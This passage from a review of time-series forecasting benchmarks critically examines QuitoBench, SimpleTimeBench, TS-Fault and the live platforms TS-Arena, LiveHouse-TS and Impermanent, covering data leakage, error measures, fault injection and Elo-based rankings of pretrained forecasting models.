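A pure daily wave has all its variation at one frequency, so $F=1$, while random noise spreads its variation evenly over all frequencies, so $F=0$. A series that spreads its variation evenly over 32 of 512 frequencies has $H=5/9$ and $F\approx0.44$. Xue and colleagues classified each measure as high if it exceeded 0.4 and low otherwise, and drew about 160 series for each of the eight combinations.

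Xue and colleagues sorted GIFT-Eval in the same way and found that 50.7 percent of its series are low on all three measures. GIFT-Eval weights tasks equally, however many series they contain, so this share does not support their conclusion that the most common type of series dominates the benchmark's scores. They also found that half of the series have fewer than 200 points, too few to test whether a model makes good use of a long history, though short records are normal for monthly and quarterly data.

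QuitoBench compares five neural networks trained on Alipay data with three zero-shot pretrained models and two statistical methods. The input is 96, 576 or 1,024 steps and the horizon 48, 288 or 512. Crossformer, which applies attention across time and channels, had the lowest average MAE, at 0.279. Chronos-2, second by rank, had an average MAE of 0.314. The table gives their MAE by type of series.

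| Season | Trend | Crossformer, high forecastability | Chronos-2, high forecastability | Crossformer, low forecastability | Chronos-2, low forecastability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.165 | **0.163** | 0.356 | **0.353** |
| High | Low | 0.199 | **0.197** | 0.239 | **0.235** |
| Low | High | **0.180** | 0.349 | **0.600** | 0.628 |
| Low | Low | **0.154** | 0.207 | **0.370** | 0.397 |

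Chronos-2 leads in all four groups with strong seasonality, by 1 or 2 percent, and Crossformer leads in the other four, by 4 to 48 percent. Xue and colleagues write that pretrained models win six of the eight groups, but in this table they win only four.

Input length has a larger effect than the type of series. With 96 input steps, the networks trained on Alipay data had an average MAE of 0.343, compared with 0.455 for the pretrained models. With 1,024 steps, the pretrained models did better, with 0.245 compared with 0.299 for the trained networks. In ten-minute data, 96 steps cover less than one daily cycle. A third of the test therefore puts the pretrained models at a disadvantage that few users would impose, which partly explains Crossformer's overall lead.

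The results also depend on the boundary between high and low. Xue and colleagues report that their findings hold for boundaries from 0.3 to 0.5, but at 0.35 the "unforecastable" series had the lower error (0.238 against 0.317), and the findings are stable only from 0.4 upwards. The balance of the groups is also uncertain. The paper reports an entropy of 1.99 bits, a measure of how evenly the series are spread. Eight equal groups would have 3 bits, and four would have 2. In the paper's test of different boundaries, only six of the eight groups contain any series at 0.4.

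All the series come from one company and one platform, and they share a stated test period of 23 days in July and August 2023. A 512-hour forecast takes up 21 of those days, so the overlapping test windows contain little independent evidence. Each value is the highest reading in its interval, not the total, which makes the series more jagged than ordinary traffic counts. Xue and colleagues reply that their ranking of models closely matches the one on public long-horizon and road-traffic data, with a rank correlation of 0.865. This agreement supports the overall order but not the results for each type of series.

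### Finer groups and chance winners

Every extra group gives a model another chance to look better by luck. If two equally good models were tested at the 5 percent level in eight independent groups, at least one group would show a "significant" difference 34 percent of the time ($1-0.95^8$). With TIME's 14 groups, the figure would be 51 percent if the groups were independent, but they overlap, so the actual figure is somewhat different.

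TIME's leaderboard also lets readers combine its seven yes-or-no features, which gives 128 combinations. Each has about 52 series on average, many of them from the same cloud machines. For almost any good model, a reader who searches these combinations will find one where it comes first. Small reversals in TIME, such as TimesFM-2.5's half-percent lead, are therefore weak evidence, but Crossformer's 48 percent lead in one QuitoBench group is too large to be explained by this kind of luck. Readers can avoid this problem by choosing the group that matches their own series before looking at the scores, then checking the winner on their own data.

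### Patterns that should be easy

Real series mix many features, so a model's errors on even a narrow group of them cannot show exactly what it failed to do. *Foundations without Fundamentals*, by Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, therefore introduces SimpleTimeBench, a set of artificial series whose ideal forecast is known. Its 28 generating rules include straight lines, exponential growth, sine and square waves, random noise and random walks. Each rule produces 1,024 series. The model receives 208 steps of each series and forecasts the next 48.

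Every rule has three versions. The first has a single series, the second adds an unrelated series from the same rule, and the third adds a covariate that is a copy of the target but runs 48 steps ahead of it. In the third version, the covariate's last 48 values are the values to forecast, so a model only has to copy them.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto. Chronos-2 handled many patterns almost perfectly. Its error was 1 percent of the error from forecasting the historical average on straight lines, and 3 percent on sawtooth waves. On exponential growth its error rose to 24 percent, and its forecasts there changed about half as much from step to step as the actual values did.

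Ghoroghchian and colleagues also report that the models lean towards the historical average. They measure how often a forecast falls on the same side of the true value as that average. An unbiased model's forecasts would do so half the time, but the three models' forecasts did so 66 to 80 percent of the time on trends and cycles. This measure doesn't account for the size of the miss. Chronos-2 scores 98 percent on straight lines, where its forecasts are nearly exact, so the average scores make the bias look more harmful than it is.

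The failure to use the leading covariate is much clearer. On random walks, Chronos-2's error relative to repeating the last value was 1.02 without the covariate and 0.98 with it, although copying the covariate would have brought the error to zero. When the covariate's future values were known, Chronos-2 forecast random walks almost perfectly. Its weakness is in detecting that one series leads another, and an average over all tasks with covariates can hide this.

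Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on one kind of pattern at a time showed that the network can at least partly learn each skill. Training on exponential growth improved three measures of those forecasts by more than 50 percent, and training on noise and random series with leading covariates cut the error by 17 to 24 percent. Training on the whole suite at once typically brought gains of only 1 to 5 percent, and the model still made little use of the covariates. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot learn all the patterns together, but acknowledge that longer or different training might work.

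Two further tests check whether the weakness matters outside artificial data:

| Test | DLinear, target only | DLinear, with covariate | Chronos-2, target only | Chronos-2, with covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River flow | 8.82 | **6.69** | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| Nvidia share price | 11.29 | **4.29** | 10.56 | 9.90 |

The figures are MASE. The river test is the only realistic case here, because the covariate in the Nvidia test is the future share price itself, which no forecaster has. The river test uses two gauges about 100 miles apart, where changes reach the second roughly 14 hours after the first. DLinear, with 840 parameters, gained far more from the extra gauge than Chronos-2 did, but the two ended up less than 1 percent apart. Chronos-2 therefore missed a possible improvement more than it failed.

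### Forecasts from faulty data

The benchmarks described so far give models a correct history, but sensors freeze, drift and drop readings. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the *TIMERECIPE* team) argue that the usual robustness tests are too artificial because they add random noise or delete random values. A frozen sensor produces a fault with a beginning and a shape, and a monitoring system often loses data just when the system it watches is under stress. Zhao and colleagues want stress tests built from such scenarios, with settings an expert would recognise, such as the size of a shock or the failure rate of a sensor.

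They built four kinds of fault and insert each one into the part of the history that matters most to the forecast:

- A shock adds a spike, a burst or a temporary shift and distorts its timing.
- A dependency fault makes several channels react to the same event with the wrong delay, size or direction.
- A regime fault changes the trend, season and volatility near the end of the history and removes blocks of readings around the change.
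- A cascade starts with one broken sensor and spreads errors to related channels.

The test covers 21 models, six of the long-horizon datasets, and five levels of fault severity. Every model forecasts 96 steps from a clean history of 336 steps and again from the faulty version, and both forecasts are compared with the same true future values. The pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, ran zero-shot, so the study does not show whether fine-tuning would help them.

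Shocks raised the MSE by a median of only 3.7 percent and dependency faults by 0.1 percent, while regime faults raised it by a median of about 18,000 percent and cascades by about 1,400 percent. The table ranks robustness by each model's median percentage increase in error.

| Model | Clean MSE | Faulty MSE | Clean rank | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | **0.449** | 21.6 | **1** | 7 |
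| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 2 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 3 | 21 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.680 | **0.775** | 12 | 3 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 14 | 2 |
| TCN, a convolutional network | 0.874 | 7.4 | 16 | **1** |
| Naive forecast | 1.238 | 129.5 | 21 | 4 |

In these tests, models that were more accurate on clean data were not systematically better or worse on faulty data. Ranking the 21 models by their average MSE on faulty data gives a correlation with the clean ranking of about 0.05, and N-BEATS, the most accurate on clean data, had the fourth-lowest faulty error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that accurate models tend to be fragile, because their rankings for clean accuracy and robustness have a correlation of −0.544. But their robustness ranking puts the naive forecast fourth, although its error on faulty data is 166 times the LSTM's. Half of the test settings contain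 the two mild faults, so a median over all settings falls near the border between mild and severe and is a poor measure of error under the severe faults.

The severe faults also distort the history by extreme amounts. The naive forecast's error measures how far the end of the faulty history lies from the true future. If the errors are on standardised values, as is usual for these datasets, that distance is typically about 16 standard deviations under regime faults and cascades, and about five even at the mildest level. A simple check for implausible readings would stop many such histories before they reached a model.

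The regime fault has a deeper problem, because the test changes the history to a new regime but keeps the true future in the old one. When a real power grid enters emergency operation, the next hours usually belong to the new regime too, so a model that follows the change is right, but in this test it gets an enormous error. A model that ignored its input and always forecast the training average would have the same error on faulty and clean data, a ratio of exactly 1, which counts as perfect robustness. The LSTM and GRU, with MSEs of about 0.78 on faulty data, may score well partly because they react weakly to recent values. Keeping the old future makes more sense for a broken sensor, since the fault does not change the quantity that the sensor measures.

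Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the faults, modelling them on documented failures in energy, finance and medicine, rather than taking them from incident logs. They leave tests on field data to later work, but a company with logs of its own outages could run such a test now. Real incidents come with a record of what happened next, so the test could score a model on whether it follows a lasting change as well as on whether it ignores a broken sensor.

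## Forecasts registered before the outcome exists

Almost every test described so far used outcomes that already existed when the researchers ran the models. The live M6 competition was an exception, but it ended after a year. Live benchmarks collect forecasts every day, before the outcomes exist, and let new models join at any time.

### How a round works on TS-Arena

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Arena*, describe a live platform that they run at Paderborn University and first presented in December 2025. They are the team that traced the leaks in pretrained models' training data. A daily round on German electricity consumption works like this:

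1. At 8:00 UTC, a time published in advance, the platform opens the round.
2. It gives every participant the latest 1,000 values of ten series. At one reading every 15 minutes, this is about ten days of history.
3. Each model forecasts the next 96 values, which cover one day, and its operator uploads the forecasts.
4. The platform stops accepting forecasts at 8:14, before the next reading.
5. When all 96 true values have arrived, the platform computes each model's MASE and updates the ratings.

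Registering forecasts before the outcome exists prevents direct leakage, because no model can have trained on the values being predicted, and indirect leakage, because no related series has reached the forecast period. Researchers also cannot choose a set-up after seeing the outcome.

Registering a forecast in advance prevents leakage only if the values it predicts are still unknown, and a value may be known before the hour it refers to. A midday auction sets German day-ahead electricity prices for the whole of the next day, so those prices are already set when TS-Arena's German price rounds open at 14:00 UTC or later. For these series, registration works only if the forecast starts after the last published price.

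### A year of electricity data

The platform began with 186 energy series on consumption, generation and prices. They come from the German market data service SMARD, the Finnish grid operator Fingrid, and Gridstatus, which collects data from American grid operators. Meyer and colleagues grouped the series into 14 challenges, half with 15-minute data and a one-day horizon, and half with hourly data and a three-day horizon. They entered 20 versions of pretrained models and three simple rules, including the seasonal naive forecast. They did not enter ARIMA, exponential smoothing or an average of statistical methods, so the results give little evidence on whether pretrained models beat strong statistical methods.

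The published results come from a backtest of 2025 rather than from forecasts registered live. Each model was supposed to enter on its release date, since it could not have trained on later data. The backtest has more than 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million test values.

To rank models that entered on different dates, Meyer and colleagues compared each pair only on rounds that both had completed, and turned the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of rounds that A wins is

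$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

| Model | Release | Rounds | Elo | 95% interval | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 17 October 2025 | 1,488 | **1289** | 1188–1371 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 29 May 2025 | 3,319 | 1270 | 1184–1343 | **0.682** |
| Moirai 2.0 | 12 November 2025 | 1,150 | 1263 | 1167–1350 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 15 September 2025 | 1,902 | 1240 | 1138–1326 | 0.747 |
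| Chronos-Bolt, base size | 26 November 2024 | 5,090 | 1214 | 1126–1308 | 0.723 |
| Seasonal naive | – | 5,105 | 922 | 810–1039 | 0.975 |

By these ratings, Chronos-2 should beat the seasonal naive forecast in 89 percent of rounds but should beat TiRex in only 53 percent. The top four models were all released during the year, and the best model available in January finished fifth.

The round counts do not fit the rule about release dates. With 14 challenges and one round of each per day, Chronos-2 could have completed at most 14 × 76 = 1,064 rounds between its release and the end of the year, but the results list 1,488. The counts for each data source would make sense if one of the two Finnish challenges scored every model over the whole year and some American rounds also started too early. About 28 percent of Chronos-2's rounds and 39 percent of Moirai 2.0's would then predate the models'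 releases, so their training data could overlap with those rounds.

The average MASE values are not comparable either, because they cover different periods and mixtures of series. The Finnish data, which were the hardest to forecast, make up 30 percent of Chronos-2's rounds but only 14 percent of Chronos-Bolt's. This helps explain why Chronos-2 has both a higher rating and a higher average error.

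The intervals are also a poor guide to how much evidence supports a rating. Meyer and colleagues replayed the rounds in 500 random orders and took the range of the resulting ratings. Chronos-Bolt's interval after 5,090 rounds is as wide as Chronos-2's after 1,488, and the seasonal naive forecast has the widest in the table, although they expected models with long records to have narrow intervals. An Elo rating updated with a fixed step size keeps fluctuating, however long the record is. Every replay also uses the same rounds, so the intervals do not show how the ranking might differ in another year.

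The leading model also depended on the type of series. On German 15-minute data, TiRex had the highest rating for prices and generation, while Chronos-Bolt had the highest for consumption. Consumption was much easier to forecast. IBM's FlowState had a MASE of 0.229 on consumption, 64 percent below the seasonal naive forecast's 0.643. On generation, TiRex had a MASE of 0.852, compared with 1.290 for the seasonal naive forecast.

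Meyer and colleagues have since replaced TS-Arena's Elo rating with an "Arena Score" based on the ratio of models' errors on each series. Unlike Elo, this score accounts for the size of each win. TS-Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could hold given the intervals.

### LiveHouse-TS: one month and ten datasets

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of data. The platform, presented in August 2026, collects 17 datasets from 11 domains, with readings taken at intervals from one second to one year. For each value, it stores the time the value refers to, the time it became public and the time the platform fetched it. A forecast may use only values that were public when the platform issued the task.

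The platform sends each model the history, the horizon and the frequency of a series, but not the dataset's name. It freezes the forecast and computes the errors once the whole target period has passed. Models receive no scores for periods before they joined.

The first results cover 1 June to 1 July 2026. They include only ten datasets because the other seven had gaps. Wen and colleagues ran eight pretrained models and four statistical baselines: the seasonal naive forecast, a moving average, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. The table shows which model ranked first in each domain by root mean squared error (RMSE), mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and CRPS.

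| Domain (datasets) | RMSE | MAPE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality (1) | TiRex | Sundial | Toto |
| Bitcoin price (1) | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | Moirai 2.0 |
| Earthquake counts (1) | TimesFM-2.5 | Moirai 2.0 | Moirai 2.0 |
| River flow (1) | TiRex | TiRex | Sundial |
| Ocean (2) | Sundial | TimesFM-2.5 | Sundial |
| Weather (3) | Moirai 2.0 | Toto | Toto |
| Web traffic (1) | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | Moirai 2.0 |

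No domain has the same winner by all three measures. No baseline won a domain, but exponential smoothing came fourth by RMSE on Bitcoin, earthquakes and river flow, ahead of five pretrained models. On Shanghai temperatures its RMSE was 7.68, against 1.37 for the seasonal naive forecast, probably because it was badly configured for daily cycles.

Most of these domains are also very small. Web traffic, for example, consists of daily views of one Wikipedia article, "Time series", and river flow comes from one gauge on the Potomac.

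### Three measures of the same air

The air-quality data are hourly readings of fine-particle pollution in Shanghai, and the models forecast 24 hours ahead. The table gives each error, with its rank among the 12 methods in brackets.

| Model | RMSE | MAPE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | **10.8** (1) | 0.315 (3) | 0.436 (6) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 11.2 (2) | 0.314 (2) | 0.518 (10) |
| Chronos-2 | 11.4 (3) | 0.329 (4) | 0.445 (7) |
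| ARIMA | 15.3 (4) | 0.439 (9) | 0.457 (8) |
| Sundial | 19.2 (8) | **0.282** (1) | 0.257 (2) |
| Moirai 2.0 | 19.2 (9) | 0.341 (6) | 0.260 (3) |
| Toto | 40.7 (12) | 0.333 (5) | **0.245** (1) |

Each measure gives weight to different hours and different parts of a forecast. RMSE squares the errors, so a few hours of heavy smog can largely determine the score. MAPE divides each error by the actual value, so an error of 10 counts as 50 percent when the true level is 20 and as 10 percent when it is 100. The platform computes RMSE from a model's mean forecast, MAPE from its median and CRPS from nine quantiles. A few extreme simulated futures can pull a model's mean far off while barely moving its median or those quantiles, which probably explains why Toto ranks last by RMSE and first by CRPS. CRPS averaged over all hours would be a poor guide for a health agency that issues smog warnings, because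 the agency would care most about high readings.

The measures explain only part of this reshuffling, because Wen and colleagues seem to have scored two groups of models differently. On Bitcoin, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS both have a MAPE of 0.010, but TimesFM-2.5 has a CRPS of 0.136 and TabPFN-TS has a CRPS of 0.010. Chronos-2, TiRex and all four baselines show the same inflation as TimesFM-2.5, but the other five pretrained models do not. The two groups may also have been tested on different days. On temperatures at San Francisco airport, the standard deviation of squared error across forecasts was about 26 to 27 for the seven methods with inflated CRPS and less than 4 for the other five.

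Comparisons within a group are safer, but the ranking still depends on the measure. Among Toto, Moirai 2.0, Sundial, Chronos-Bolt and TabPFN-TS, Toto ranks last on air quality by RMSE, second by MAPE and first by CRPS. Among Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-2.5 ranks second on air quality by RMSE, first by MAPE and last by CRPS.

### Did live data overturn the static rankings?

Wen and colleagues report that the ranking by CRPS reverses on live data. Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 lead GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, but Moirai 2.0 and Toto lead on live data. They attribute the reversal to differences in how well the models forecast changing data. The scoring problem is a simpler explanation, since the three models that fell are exactly the pretrained models with inflated CRPS.

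A second analysis by the same team supports this. It uses a later snapshot, compares each pair of models only on tasks that both completed, and weights every dataset equally. Chronos-2 has the highest average win rate by CRPS, at 63.4 percent, followed by TiRex at 61.5 and Moirai 2.0 at 54.6. By squared error, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Chronos-2 lead, with win rates within about one percentage point of each other. When models are compared on shared tasks, the live ranking largely agrees with the static ones.

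In four weekly rankings by CRPS, from the end of June to late July 2026, the lead moved among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that no model can hold first place for long, but models of nearly equal quality would also swap places by chance.

Rankings also change between rounds in event forecasting. FutureX is a weekly contest in which AI systems predict real events, with new questions each round. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), one system placed fourth, second, first and sixth in four successive rounds from April 2026, so the third round alone would have made it look like the best.

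### Impermanent: forecasting GitHub activity

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) is a third live benchmark for time series. It uses hourly, daily, weekly and monthly counts of new issues, proposed code changes, code uploads and stars for 400 popular GitHub repositories. Its baselines, which include ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, are stronger than those of the other two platforms.

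In the first snapshot, up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models took the top four places, and TimesFM-2.5 had the lowest median error by both MASE and CRPS. Garza and colleagues divide each error by that of a model that always forecasts zero. TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.609 by MASE and 1.055 by CRPS, so by CRPS even the top model's median result was slightly worse than forecasting zero. Many repositories probably have long quiet periods, when a forecast of zero is hard to beat.

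The snapshot uses only four or five test dates per frequency. The monthly test starts on 1 October 2025, before Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 were released, so those models cannot have made their first monthly forecasts in advance.

| | TS-Arena | LiveHouse-TS | Impermanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 186 energy series | 17 datasets, 11 domains | 400 GitHub repositories |
| First results | Backtest of 2025 | June 2026, ten datasets | Up to 12 February 2026 |
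| Statistical methods beyond simple rules | None | ARIMA, exponential smoothing | Five, including ARIMA and Theta |
| Late or revised data | Stores every version of a value | Records when each value became public | Leaves out the latest test date |

### What live testing costs

A three-day forecast can be scored after three days, but LiveHouse-TS also includes five-year forecasts of China's annual economic output. A forecast issued in 2026 will have no complete score until after 2030. For researchers who cannot wait, TS-Arena's *Backtesting Archive* publishes the histories, registered forecasts and true values every quarter, starting with the first quarter of 2026. Researchers can test a new model on the archive if its training data end before the test period, but they must label the scores as their own. They could still tune a model to the published outcomes, so only the live rounds fully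 protect against such tuning.

Live tests draw on a narrow range of data because they need sources that publish quickly and often. This favours electricity grids, weather stations and websites over the quarterly and yearly business series of M4. TS-Arena covers only energy, and Meyer and colleagues left out power generation from coal and gas because its long runs of zeros and occasional spikes gave very high errors. Grid operators still have to forecast the output of those plants. None of TS-Arena's data feeds supply covariates such as the weather, which would help most on such series.

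Grid operators correct their figures after publishing them, so a test that uses the corrected history gives models better data than a forecaster had at the time. TS-Arena can reconstruct what was known at any moment since it began recording, but its 2025 backtest may use corrected values. When a model fails to return a forecast on LiveHouse-TS, the platform drops only that model's result for that task. This keeps the benchmark running but lets a model miss hard tasks without a direct penalty. Comparing models on shared tasks limits the advantage of missing them.

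Models join live benchmarks at different times, so a model that joins in June is not tested on the previous winter, which earlier entrants had to forecast. TS-Arena and LiveHouse-TS both address this by comparing pairs of models on shared tasks. TS-Arena ranks a model only after four weeks of results and complete forecasts for at least half of a challenge's tasks since it joined. LiveHouse-TS requires each pair to share at least 30 tasks from five datasets over seven days, and each model needs three such opponents.

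Outside participants on LiveHouse-TS run their models on their own servers, so nobody else can check that a model stays the same after it enters the benchmark. TS-Arena runs its reference models itself, using the developers' official code and recommended settings, and invites the developers to check the set-up.

A four-week record can be too short to separate skill from luck. Suppose one model beats another in 55 percent of rounds in the long run. After 28 daily rounds of one challenge, there is still nearly a one in four chance that the better model has lost more rounds than it has won. Telling 55 percent from an even contest takes about 400 independent rounds, or more than a year of one challenge. Running 14 challenges a day shortens the wait, but by less than a factor of 14, because one windy week or public holiday affects many of the series at once. The seven-day minimum on LiveHouse-TS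 may cover only one spell of weather.
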